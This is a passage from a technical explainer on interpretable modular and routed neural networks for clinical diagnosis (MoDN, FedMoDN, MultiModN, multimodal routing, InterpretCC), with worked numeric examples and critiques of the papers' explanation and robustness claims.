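Here *E*ₜ is the encoder for that question, *D*ᵈ is the decoder for diagnosis *d*, and *p*ₜ(*d*) is the probability of that diagnosis after *t* answers. In the preprint by Trottet, Vogels and colleagues, the modules are small networks with one or two hidden layers. In a shorter version, by Trottet and colleagues (2022), an encoder computes a change and adds it to the previous state. If the clinician skips a question, its encoder doesn't run and the state stays the same. An ordinary network needs a number for every input, so its developers have to fill the gaps with a guess, such as the average.

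Suppose a clinician asks about a cough, does a malaria test and counts the child's breaths. With invented numbers and a state of only two entries, the consultation might look like this:

| Latest answer | State | Pneumonia | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | (0.0, 0.0) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| cough: yes | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| malaria test: negative | (0.5, −0.8) | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| breaths per minute: 56 | (1.4, −0.8) | 0.62 | 0.02 |

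MoDN counts a diagnosis as present if its probability is above 0.5, so it diagnoses pneumonia only after the third answer. The clinician sees a grid with a row for each diagnosis and a column for each question, coloured by probability from blue (absent) through white (uncertain) to red (present).

### Training on unfinished consultations

The training loss covers every step, not just the last one:

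L = Σ ℓ(pₜ(d), y(d)) + R, summed over all consultations, diagnoses and steps

As before, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the right answer. If the child in the example has pneumonia and not malaria, the pneumonia predictions add 1.90, 1.39, 1.27 and 0.48 to the loss, and the four malaria predictions add 0.23 in total. The early steps contribute most of the loss, so training also improves predictions for consultations that have just begun. Before the first question, the state is the same for every child, so the network can do no better than output the share of training children who have each diagnosis.

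The term *R* penalises large changes of state. If the state has *n* entries,

R = (1/n) Σ ‖sₜ − sₜ₋₁‖², summed over all consultations and steps

The double bars stand for the length of the change. In the example, the squared lengths are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.81, so this child's data add 1.48/2 = 0.74 to the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the state from changing more than an answer requires. Because the lengths are squared, one change of length 1 adds twice as much to the penalty as two changes of length 0.5 in the same direction. The penalty therefore slightly favors spreading a change over several questions, which could make a decisive question look less decisive than it is. Sudden changes can still happen. For one child in the test data, the network became confident of "fever without source" as soon as the clinician recorded that fever was the only symptom.

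The preprint describes an optional extra loss that penalises any change of state when an encoder runs again on the same answer. If a nurse enters the same temperature twice, the second entry should not count as new evidence.

### Results on 3,192 consultations

The data came from a randomised trial of digital decision support in nine outpatient departments in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, between 2014 and 2016. All 3,192 patients were between two months and five years old and had a fever. Trottet and colleagues used 33 questions and measurements to predict eight diagnoses, including malaria, pneumonia, anaemia and malnutrition. A child could have several of these or none. The questionnaire's branching rules had produced over 200 different sets of questions.

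For each diagnosis, the macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting the disease and one for detecting its absence. Across the diagnoses, it averaged 0.749 for MoDN, 0.651 for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) and 0.620 for an undivided neural network. MoDN did significantly better than at least one of the other two models on every diagnosis except malaria, which depends mostly on a single test. MoDN's probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of predictions of 0.7, for example, were correct.

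These results don't show that modules caused the improvement. The two other models received average values in place of missing answers, while MoDN skipped them, so some of its lead may come from handling missing data better. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of patient data, can also handle missing values without filling them in, but Trottet and colleagues didn't compare MoDN with them. The test patients also came from the same clinics and years as the training patients, so the study doesn't show how well MoDN would predict in other clinics or years.

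Missing answers create a further problem. A question appears only when earlier answers make it relevant, so a network can learn from which answers are missing instead of from what the child has. MoDN's separate modules can still pick up such patterns, although Trottet and colleagues argue that they can't. An unasked question can't affect the prediction through its own encoder, but an encoder can learn from the fact that it is running. If the question about how long diarrhoea has lasted appears only when the child has diarrhoea, its encoder can raise the probability of diarrhoea whatever number the clinician enters. The display would show the rise as the effect of "duration: 3 days", although the number itself might have had no effect.

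### Moving modules between clinics and freezing them

Clinics often can't share patient records, and they don't all have the same tests. Trottet and colleagues simulated this by splitting the Tanzanian data into a "source" set of 2,068 children and a "target" set of 516. They deleted features at random from the source set so that the two sets had 60%, 80%, 90% or 100% of their features in common.

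In one experiment, the researchers trained the modules on the source set, moved them to the target set, added modules for the missing features and trained everything further. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on both sets together, at every level of overlap. At 80% and 100% overlap, it was also significantly better than a model trained only on the 516 target children, but not at 60% or 90%. A clinic that asks many questions the other does not may therefore do almost as well by training on its own data alone.

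In the other experiment, they froze the source modules' parameters and trained only the encoders for the new features. The results again came close to those from training on all the data together. Freezing the modules addresses a practical problem for medical software, since retraining an undivided network to include a new test can change its predictions for every patient, which would invalidate a costly clinical trial of the old version.

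Freezing preserves the old predictions for any child who doesn't get the new test. If a clinic adds a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but doesn't use it on the child in the example, the probability of pneumonia stays at exactly 0.62. For a child who does get the test, the new encoder changes the state, and the frozen decoders may receive states unlike any in their training. If the measurement comes early in the consultation, it also changes the state that every later encoder receives. The old trial therefore provides no direct evidence about consultations that include the new test, and someone still has to validate those, whatever regulators require for the rest.

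### FedMoDN: one model from many small clinics

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting patient records in one place. Each clinic trains a copy on its own patients and sends the parameters to a central server, which averages them and sends back the result. Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, applied this to MoDN one module at a time. If *n* clinics trained module *m* in a given round, and clinic *h* ended the round with parameters ψₕ, the new parameters are

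ψ = (1/n) Σₕ ψₕ, summed over the clinics that trained m

Suppose two of three clinics have a pulse oximeter, and one parameter in the encoder for its readings is 0.4 at one clinic and 0.6 at the other. The server averages the two values to 0.5, and the third clinic neither trains nor stores this encoder. Patient records stay at the clinics, but Trottet and colleagues point out that the method does not formally guarantee privacy. It has no added protection against someone inferring patient data from the parameters.

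The full dataset contains about 130,000 visits to 92 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda by children under 15. The facilities used ePOCT+, a digital tool whose fixed rules guide clinicians through a consultation and propose diagnoses. Trottet and colleagues trained on far fewer visits, using 70% of the data from each of 30 facilities with no more than 500 patients each. They chose small facilities because these have the most to gain from a shared model. They kept another 18 facilities out of training to test the model in new places. The inputs were 30 clinical variables, and the targets were eight common diagnoses.

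They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how many of a model's positive predictions are correct as the prediction threshold changes. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of patients who have the disease. At the 18 new facilities, FedMoDN averaged 0.80, compared with 0.77 for an undivided federated network. FedMoDN also did better there than a MoDN trained on the pooled records of all 30 facilities. Trottet and colleagues suspect that pooled training fits the largest facilities too closely, while federated averaging gives each facility equal weight.

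FedMoDN's lead over the undivided network grew as more information was missing. The researchers randomly removed recorded features from the data of patients they had set aside for testing at the 30 training facilities. The lead rose from 4% with nothing removed to 12% with 30% of features removed, 15% with half removed and 22% with 70% removed. These are relative differences, not percentage points, so a 22% lead could mean 0.61 against 0.50.

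In another test, each facility recorded only 25 of the 30 features or five of the eight diagnoses, chosen at random. FedMoDN lost little accuracy in either case. The undivided network handled missing features, but its accuracy fell sharply when facilities recorded different diagnoses, because each facility then trained the shared parameters to predict different things. In FedMoDN, a facility that doesn't record malaria leaves the malaria decoder unchanged.

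### Which parts of the training matter

During training, the original MoDN followed the order of the questionnaire and shuffled only questions that belonged together, so Trottet and colleagues couldn't guarantee its performance when a clinician asked the questions in another order. FedMoDN shuffles all of a child's answers at every training step and computes the loss after each answer, so it is trained to predict from many different subsets of the answers.

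The researchers removed these two parts of the training one at a time. Without shuffling, the model did as well as before when no additional features were missing, but its performance collapsed when some were. A model trained to predict only after the last answer had a similar problem. When many features were missing, both models did worse than the undivided network.

Modules alone therefore don't make a model robust to missing answers; it also has to train on incomplete consultations. The undivided network partly did so, since a share of its features was blanked out at random during training, and this probably helped it outperform the two weakened versions of FedMoDN. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap a better training method for undivided networks could close.

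### What a step's contribution means

MoDN's simplest explanation is the change in a diagnosis's probability after each answer. In the example, the cough raised the probability of pneumonia by 10 percentage points, the malaria test by 3 and the breathing rate by 34. These contributions always add up to the total change, here 47 points.

But they depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the same clinician counts the breaths first, and each encoder makes the same change to the state as before. With the decoder used for the table, the results would be:

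| Answer | Contribution if breaths come last (points) | Contribution if breaths come first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| cough: yes | +10 | +16 |
| malaria test: negative | +3 | +3 |
| breaths per minute: 56 | +34 | +28 |

The final state and probability are the same, but the contributions differ because a given change of state moves the probability more when the probability is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. In the real network, an encoder's change to the state also depends on the state it receives, so the contributions can differ more, and the final prediction can also depend on the order.

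Training with questions in random order encourages the model to reach the same final prediction whatever the order. But how much each answer contributes still depends on what the clinician already knew, and this would be true even if the model's probabilities were exactly correct. So "the breathing rate added 34 points" faithfully describes one step in one consultation, but is a poor guide to how important breathing rates are in general.

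### When two findings duplicate each other

Trottet and colleagues define a second measure, which compares the final prediction with what the network predicts when one answer is left out. If *x* stands for all the child's answers, the contribution of answer *j* to diagnosis *y* is

Δ = P(y | x) − P(y | x without j)

MoDN makes this easy to compute, because leaving out an answer means not running that answer's encoder. FedMoDN's training always includes incomplete sets of answers, which prepares it for such changes, as Madsen and colleagues' validity condition requires. The 2023 network was trained less on gaps that the questionnaire would never produce, so leaving out an early answer might produce a state unlike those in its training.

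However, these leave-one-out scores can hide an important finding when another answer carries the same information. Suppose the clinician records 56 breaths per minute and also ticks "fast breathing: yes". With the other answers unchanged, the network might give these probabilities:

| Breathing information available | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| neither answer | 0.28 |
| breaths per minute only | 0.62 |
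| "fast breathing" only | 0.62 |
| both | 0.62 |

Leaving out either answer alone doesn't change the probability, because the other one remains. Both therefore get a score of 0.62 − 0.62 = 0, although leaving out both would lower the probability by 34 points and reverse the diagnosis. A clinician who saw the two zeros could easily conclude that breathing had played no part. Each score correctly measures the effect of leaving out one answer, but a clinician probably has a different question in mind.

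The opposite can happen when two findings matter only in combination. If the probability is 0.20 with at most one of them and 0.70 with both, each gets a leave-one-out score of 50 points. The scores add up to 100 points, but the two findings together raise the probability by only 50.

In the duplicate example, a step-by-step display would give all 34 points to whichever answer came first. Averaging over both orders, as the widely used post-hoc method SHAP does, gives each answer 17 points. This division is fairer, but it doesn't describe any single consultation. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because 30 answers have more than a billion possible subsets, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample.

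In the 2023 study, Trottet and colleagues randomly dropped one feature from each strongly correlated pair. This made leave-one-out scores more informative, but it left to chance which of the two features a clinician would see in the explanation.

The 2026 paper compares FedMoDN's leave-one-out scores with those of a model trained at a single facility that had very few cases of anaemia and malaria. FedMoDN relied on the haemoglobin level for anaemia and on the malaria test for malaria, as doctors would. The local model missed both diagnoses and gave weight to features such as neck stiffness and age. The comparison is a useful check that FedMoDN learned two obvious relationships, but it doesn't test whether FedMoDN's scores are informative when several symptoms overlap, which is where they are most likely to mislead.

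### The state remains unreadable

The name of a MoDN module identifies the new information it receives, but doesn't guarantee what it does with that information. The "cough" encoder receives only the answer about the cough as new information, so it can't confuse a cough with a rash in the way that the driving network confused pedestrians with red lights. But it also receives the whole state, and the way it combines the two has no label. Nobody can say what the right output of a "cough" encoder would be, as they can for a find module, so there is no way to measure its module-wise faithfulness.

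The invented state above was easy to read because its first entry tracked pneumonia and its second tracked malaria. Real states have more entries, and nothing in the training ties an entry to a particular disease or symptom. Trottet and colleagues acknowledge that the state can become uninterpretable. They drew a two-dimensional map in which children with similar states appear close together. Children with the same diagnosis often formed clusters. Those with fever without source formed four separate clusters, and the researchers suggest only that the fevers may have had different unknown causes. The map shows that the state contains information about the diagnosis, but not how the decoders use it.

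The preprint also tested decoders that recover earlier answers from the state or predict answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Such decoders could show that the state still contains the child's temperature, for example, but the pneumonia decoder might ignore it.

### What the results mean for patients

FedMoDN's high scores don't show that it can tell which disease a child has, because its training labels are the diagnoses that ePOCT+ proposed. For instance, ePOCT+ diagnoses acute diarrhoea whenever a child has had diarrhoea for less than 14 days. A network that learns this rule reproduces the tool's diagnosis whether or not it is correct. Trottet and colleagues compared FedMoDN with a shallow decision tree and concluded that such simple rules don't account for most of its performance. However, a shallow tree can't represent long chains of rules, so FedMoDN may still have learned some.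 They recommend testing it next on data that didn't come from a rule-based tool.

Mistakes in the recorded data are another problem. In *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025) observed 188 consultations at the ten of 16 Rwandan health centres with the most irregular ePOCT+ data. Staff measured weight incorrectly in 70% of children and temperature in 67%, and they skipped the breathing rate in 43%. They sometimes answered "no" to a question without examining the child. Assessments were also incomplete in Tanzania. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, clinicians using ePOCT+ assessed 46.4% of 14 major symptoms and signs, compared with 26.3% for those giving usual care.

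Test results can be wrong too. *Clinical relevance of low-density Plasmodium falciparum parasitemia in untreated febrile children*, which studied the same 3,192 children as MoDN, describes how researchers had to repeat malaria tests after health authorities reported that one batch gave too many false positives.

Such errors are hard to detect when the labels come from the tool. Suppose a child has pneumonia, but the health worker enters a normal breathing rate without counting. ePOCT+ may then miss the pneumonia, and the child's label will be "no pneumonia". If FedMoDN also predicts no pneumonia, the test counts its prediction as correct. An explanation that the normal breathing rate lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia would be faithful to the network, even though the child has pneumonia and the breathing rate was never counted.

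Clinical trials have tested ePOCT+, the rule-based tool, but not the neural networks. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ or usual care. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of first visits with ePOCT+ and 70.1% without it, and about the same share of children had not recovered after a week (3.7% and 3.8%). The intervention also included extra tests and mentoring for staff, so these results can't be attributed to the rules alone. Karoui and colleagues report that in Rwanda, ePOCT+ improved adherence to guidelines but not patients' health.

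MoDN and FedMoDN have so far made predictions only for past consultations. As a later step, Trottet and colleagues propose a silent prospective evaluation, in which the network would make predictions during real consultations without influencing care. Neither paper tested whether clinicians notice more of the network's mistakes when they can see how each answer changed its predictions.

Other researchers are already adapting the design. *MultiMoDN* (2023) extends it to images and text. *Measurement-Based Mental Health Care for Adolescents in Africa* (Moffett, Bitta and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for AfriCAT, a planned adaptive questionnaire for depression and anxiety based on interviews with 5,155 Kenyans aged 10 to 17. The team will develop two methods for it, MoDN and a more traditional statistical model that estimates how severe a person's symptoms are.

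AfriCAT would give the network a larger role in the layout. The team plans to compare methods for choosing the next question and deciding when to stop, so that adolescents can answer fewer questions. Because few of those interviewed had a disorder, some versions will give positive cases extra weight in training. This can make the predicted probabilities too high, so the team plans to check their calibration. Moffett and colleagues will test the questionnaire by simulation on the existing interviews, not in a clinical trial, and leave prospective studies in Kenya and South Africa to later research.

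## MultiModN and multimodal routing: predictions from hospital records

MoDN has a module for each question a clinician might ask. Hospital records also contain X-rays, written reports and hourly measurements, and many patients lack some of these. MultiModN (Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extends MoDN to such records with one module for each type of data. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) instead computes ten summaries of the record, called routes, and weights them separately for each patient and diagnosis.

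Both papers test their networks on MIMIC, a research database of records from a hospital in Boston. To explain the network's predictions, both present its own figures for how much each type of data counts.

### One module for each type of data

As in MoDN, encoders update a state and decoders turn it into probabilities. For MIMIC, MultiModN runs four encoders in a fixed order: demographic information, chest X-ray, notes on heart ultrasounds, and measurements over time. It skips an encoder if the patient lacks that type of data, such as an X-ray, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible layouts. The encoders are small, because pretrained networks first convert each picture or text into a list of numbers.

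Swamy and colleagues compared MultiModN with a merged model that receives the same lists, joins them end to end, fills any gaps with neutral values and processes everything at once. This approach needs a separate model for each diagnosis, while MultiModN only needs another decoder.

The two diagnoses were an enlarged heart and a widened outline of the heart and central chest. Software had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones, with 95% intervals:

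| Diagnosis | Merged model | MultiModN |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.75 (± 0.02) | 0.75 (± 0.04) |
| Widened outline | 0.69 (± 0.03) | 0.71 (± 0.03) |

The modules didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, but the test was small. It used 921 patients with all four types of data, and each test set contained only about a tenth of them. The number of different people may be lower, because in the paper's appendix Swamy and colleagues describe selecting the cases from 45,050 X-ray time points and mention several samples from the same hospital stay. They also tried a transformer, a more elaborate merged model, but it scored 0.50 on both diagnoses, which is no better than chance, so beating it is weak evidence for MultiModN.

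### What each type of data contributes

MultiModN measures a data type's contribution in two ways. The first is the change in the prediction after running a single encoder from the starting state. The second is the probability after each encoder in turn. By the first measure, the ultrasound notes mattered most, which is plausible because such notes often describe the size of the heart.

The second measure depends on the order of the encoders, as in MoDN. The first doesn't, but it may give an encoder input unlike what it received in training. All 921 patients had complete data, so during ordinary training the last encoder always received a state that the other three had already changed. The paper doesn't describe randomly skipping encoders during training. Retraining with random order and random gaps, as FedMoDN does, would show whether the contributions stay the same.

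### When a gap in the record is informative

*On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) uses a standard division of missing data into three categories. If a computer fault deletes reports at random, the reports are missing completely at random. If older patients get fewer scans and the record gives their age, the scans are missing at random, because recorded facts explain the gaps. Data are missing not at random if the gaps depend on something the record doesn't contain, such as the missing result itself. Swamy and colleagues use "missing not at random" for gaps that help predict the diagnosis.

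Suppose doctors at hospital A order heart ultrasounds mainly for patients who seem to have an enlarged heart. At hospital B, many of the sickest patients arrive from clinics without ultrasound machines, while healthy people are scanned at routine check-ups. Each hospital has 100 patients with an enlarged heart and 100 without:

| Hospital | Enlarged heart, no ultrasound note | Healthy heart, no ultrasound note |
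|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| B | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A merged model trained at hospital A can learn that the neutral filler means a healthy heart, but this rule fails at hospital B. We can measure the failure with AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. A model that uses only whether a note exists has an AUROC of 0.90 at hospital A and 0.10 at hospital B.

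Real records have similar patterns. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in one of the sickest categories had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthiest patients.

### Reversing the pattern of gaps

Swamy and colleagues created such a change artificially. They removed one type of data from up to 80% of the training cases in one class, such as patients without an enlarged heart. They then tested the models on data in which the same type was missing from the other class instead.

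At 80%, the merged model's AUROC for an enlarged heart fell to 0.385, which is worse than chance, while MultiModN lost only about 10%. The two models didn't differ significantly when the test data were complete, so the merged model could still use the data. It failed because the link between missing data and diagnosis had changed. The models also performed similarly in 30 further experiments that withheld test data regardless of diagnosis.

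A complete reversal is harsher than most changes between real hospitals, and informative gaps in the data can also improve predictions. Singh and colleagues added a marker for each missing value to a network's input, which raised AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7% when the network made predictions from complete hospital stays. For sepsis, the markers also helped at a hospital system not used for training, raising average precision from 0.537 to 0.547. But when the network predicted sepsis hour by hour, it did slightly better without the markers, because they caused more false alarms.

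Some designers therefore deliberately use the gaps in the records. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) describes a network that receives a list of the available data types and uses it to weight each type.

As in MoDN, an encoder can also learn from the presence of its input. At hospital A, 100 of the 120 patients with an ultrasound note (83%) have an enlarged heart, so MultiModN's encoder for these notes can learn to raise the probability regardless of the note's content. At hospital B, only 20 of the 120 patients with a note (17%) have an enlarged heart. This may explain part of the 10% loss, and it makes the paper's description of MultiModN as "inherently" resistant to such gaps too strong.

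To test this, researchers could give the encoder blank notes, or notes from randomly chosen patients, and see whether the average probability still rises. They could also remove notes from 80 of the 100 patients with an enlarged heart at hospital A before training the merged model, so that missing notes no longer predict the diagnosis. If this worked as well as MultiModN, modules wouldn't be necessary to solve the problem, although removing notes throws away data.

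### Ten routes through a record

The model by Hooman and colleagues uses three types of data: measurements such as vital signs and blood tests (L), notes (N) and chest X-rays (I). Three routes summarise one type each. Six more each update one type with information from another; for example, N←I updates the notes with information from the images. The tenth route, LNI, combines those six. An earlier design, *Multimodal Routing* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2020), used similar one-, two- and three-way combinations of words, gestures and voice to recognise emotions.

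Every route runs for every patient with complete data, so the layout is soft. For patient *p* and condition *c*, the model adds up the routes' vectors *e*:

d(p, c) = Σᵣ R(p, r, c) · α(p, r) · e(p, r)

A final layer turns *d* into a probability. The activation α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly route *r* is expressed for this patient, whatever the condition. The routing coefficient *R* measures how relevant the route is to one condition for this patient, and the coefficients for each condition sum to one across the routes. Hooman and colleagues call the product of α and *R* the effective weight.

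With invented numbers and only three routes, a patient with pneumonia and diabetes might get these values:

| Route | Activation | Coefficient for pneumonia | Effective weight | Coefficient for diabetes | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| N←I | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| I←N | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The activations are the same for both conditions, but the coefficients shift the emphasis from the notes and X-ray to the measurements. The paper describes a real patient, admitted with pneumonia, for whom the weights shifted in this way. I←N contributes little to either prediction because its activation is low.

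As Zhuo and colleagues found for mixture-of-experts models, a weight isn't the size of a contribution, which here also depends on the vector *e*.

### Predicting deaths and 25 conditions

Hooman and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of 6,677 stays. They also predicted 25 conditions, such as heart failure and sepsis, from the full records of 11,230 stays. The second task is closer to recognising conditions than forecasting them, because the records can include tests and reports from after a diagnosis.

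| Model | Deaths, AUROC | Deaths, F1 | Conditions, AUROC | Conditions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three data summaries | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| MoE-Health | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Ten routes | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Ten routes, pairs merely joined | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The closest competitor to the ten-route model was MoE-Health, a mixture-of-experts model whose experts handle particular combinations of data. The ten-route model's AUROC was 0.03 higher on both tasks, with reported uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.02. The last row is for a version that joins each pair more simply instead of using the six directed updates. Removing the activations or the coefficients also lowered the AUROC for deaths, to 0.71 and 0.72 respectively. These results show that the components help the model predict, but not that its weights explain the predictions.

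### Masking a type of data

Hooman and colleagues masked one or two types of data in the test cases to check what the model relies on. Masking the X-rays switches off the six routes that involve them. The coefficients of the remaining four are then rescaled to sum to one, without retraining.

| Data available | Deaths, AUROC | Conditions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
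| X-rays only | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Measurements and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Measurements and X-rays | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Hooman and colleagues describe this as "graceful degradation" and see strong synergy between measurements and notes. That fits the figures for the 25 conditions, but for deaths, measurements alone did better than measurements with notes, and clearly better than measurements with X-rays. A model that combined its inputs well could ignore an unhelpful X-ray, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.70 suggests that this model combines partial records badly.

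Masking affected some groups of conditions much more than others:

| Group | F1, all data | F1, no X-rays | F1, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Lungs and airways | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Metabolism, including diabetes | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Digestive system | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

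Some of these results make medical sense. X-rays mattered for lung disease, and diabetes and other metabolic conditions can be recognised largely from blood tests. The last row is more puzzling. For that group, 40% of the weight went to I←N, "images updated by notes", yet removing the images made almost no difference, while removing the notes lowered F1 by 80%.

Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which certain words in the notes happen to correlate with features of the images. A simpler possibility is that the model gets some diagnoses directly from the notes. According to MIMIC's documentation, its collection of notes contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports. Hooman and colleagues left out the discharge summaries because those contain the diagnoses, so the remaining notes appear to be mostly radiology reports. A report on a brain scan can name a stroke, which a chest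 X-ray can't show. Masking only the brain-scan reports would show whether the model was getting the diagnosis from them.

The reports also make the results for lung disease harder to interpret. A report on a chest X-ray describes much of what the X-ray shows, so masking only the report or only the X-ray can hide the importance of both, as with the two breathing findings in MoDN.

### What the weight on a route means

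The names of the routes suggest that a high weight on N←I means the interaction between notes and images was important. The way the model computes the route doesn't support this. For each piece of text, it uses attention to select relevant parts of the image, and then adds them to the text's own vector:

e(N←I) = average of FFN(H_N + A·V_I)

Here *H*_N holds the vectors for the notes, *V*_I holds those for the image, *A* is the attention from text to image, and FFN is a small network. If the image contributed nothing, *A*·*V*_I would be zero and the route would still summarise the notes, so a high weight on N←I could mean only that the model uses the notes twice. The reverse route, I←N, also contains information from the notes, which may be why it got 40% of the weight for strokes. Each type of data occurs in six of the ten routes, so the weights can't be divided cleanly among the types.

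This problem comes on top of the general dispute over whether weights explain predictions. Training also gives the routes no separate roles. *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tries to give its experts separate roles by replacing one type of data with random numbers during training. An expert for information found only in the notes should change its output when the notes are replaced, but not when the image is. An expert for interactions should change its output in both cases. But an expert that adds separate scores for the notes and the image would also pass this second test, so whether it captures interactions would still need checking.

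Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, provide a more direct test. They run a finished model on every combination of texts and images, including mismatched ones. For each real pair, they add the text's average score to the image's average score and subtract the overall average. The result keeps everything the text and image contribute separately and removes their interaction. Suppose a model gives these scores for pneumonia:

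| | X-ray 1 | X-ray 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Notes 2 | 0 | 2 |

This model gives a high score only when the notes and X-ray belong together. All the averages are 1, so removing the interaction gives every pair a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the model can no longer distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. If the model had only added separate scores for the notes and the X-ray, removing the interaction would not have changed its output.

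Hessel and Lee applied this to LXMERT, the model used in the audit of module outputs, and its accuracy on a set of visual questions fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on seven tasks involving social media posts, removing interactions often made little difference, even for complex models that had outperformed simpler ones. The better results of the ten-route model with directed updates are therefore weak evidence that it uses interactions.

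Researchers could test a single route, N←I, by applying the same procedure only to the notes and X-rays that enter it, keeping the patient's measurements and the other nine routes unchanged. If removing the interaction inside N←I barely affected the predictions, the route's weight would mainly reflect what the notes and X-rays contribute separately. Swapping only the X-rays would then show whether the route depends on them. Mismatched pairs can differ from the model's training data, so the researchers should also retrain the model with the interaction removed and compare the results.

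### Masking and unfamiliar input

Masking has a similar weakness. Hooman and colleagues trained the model only on patients with all three types of data. When they mask the X-rays, the remaining routes' vectors don't change, but their weighted sum can be unlike any the final layer received in training. For example, if the four remaining coefficients are 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by 2.5, and the other six routes contribute nothing. Performance can fall because of the lost information, the unfamiliar sum, or both.

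F1 adds another uncertainty because it depends on the threshold for a positive prediction. If masking the notes lowers every patient's predicted probability of a stroke, F1 can fall sharply even though the model still ranks the patients correctly. Reporting AUROC for each condition would help to distinguish such a shift from worse ranking.

Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

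The same comparison would help here. If a model retrained on measurements and notes reached an AUROC of 0.78 for deaths, and the masked model 0.74, then 0.04 of the 0.06 drop from 0.80 would be due to masking without retraining. But a retrained model can learn to use the remaining data differently, so its AUROC indicates how much information those data contain, not what the original model relied on. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) also found, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, that processing an explanation further could improve its score on Hooker and colleagues' benchmark without adding information about the model.

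A third option is to mask random types of data throughout training, so that one model would be prepared for both complete and partial records. This satisfies Madsen and colleagues' validity condition more directly, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions from partial records. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on nine datasets, including MIMIC, with the same kinds of gaps in training and testing. When whole types of data or sensor channels were missing, the mixture-of-experts models as a group lost the most AUROC in 16 of 18 comparisons. After allowing for model size, they lost about 0.02 more on average than the other designs. *MuteBench* did not test the ten-route model.

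## InterpretCC: routing by feature groups that people define

MultiModN and the ten-route network divide a patient's record by type of data. InterpretCC, short for "interpretable conditional computation", lets people choose the division. They sort the input features into named groups, such as a student's effort or regularity. For each case, a gating network selects a few groups and sends each group's features to a separate network, called an expert, which receives no other features. Each expert is therefore named before training, whereas researchers have to train a language model before they can work out what its experts do.

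Swamy, Montariol and colleagues introduced the design in *InterpretCC* (2024) and revised the paper as *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2025). The design puts into practice the argument against post-hoc explanation that some of them had made a year before the 2024 version. The gate takes every feature as input before it closes any group, so a closed group can still affect the prediction. This conflicts with the 2024 version's claim that a user can say a case got its prediction "because and only because" it belonged to certain categories.

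### How the gate opens groups

If *x* stands for all the features of a case and there are *K* groups, the output is

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ · fᵢ(M(x)ᵢ), summed over the K groups

Here *M*(*x*)ᵢ keeps only the features in group *i*, *f*ᵢ is that group's expert, and *G*(*x*)ᵢ is the weight the gate gives it. A group with a weight of zero doesn't contribute to the prediction. In a simpler version, feature gating, the gate picks individual features instead of groups, and a single network predicts from them.

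Opening or closing a group is an on-or-off choice, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. InterpretCC deals with this using the Gumbel-Softmax trick. The gate gives each group a score *s*ᵢ, and during training the system adds a random number *g*ᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This distribution has a useful property: the group with the highest total is a random draw in which each group's chance equals its softmax weight. Picking the highest total would still be an abrupt choice, so the system uses a softmax instead:

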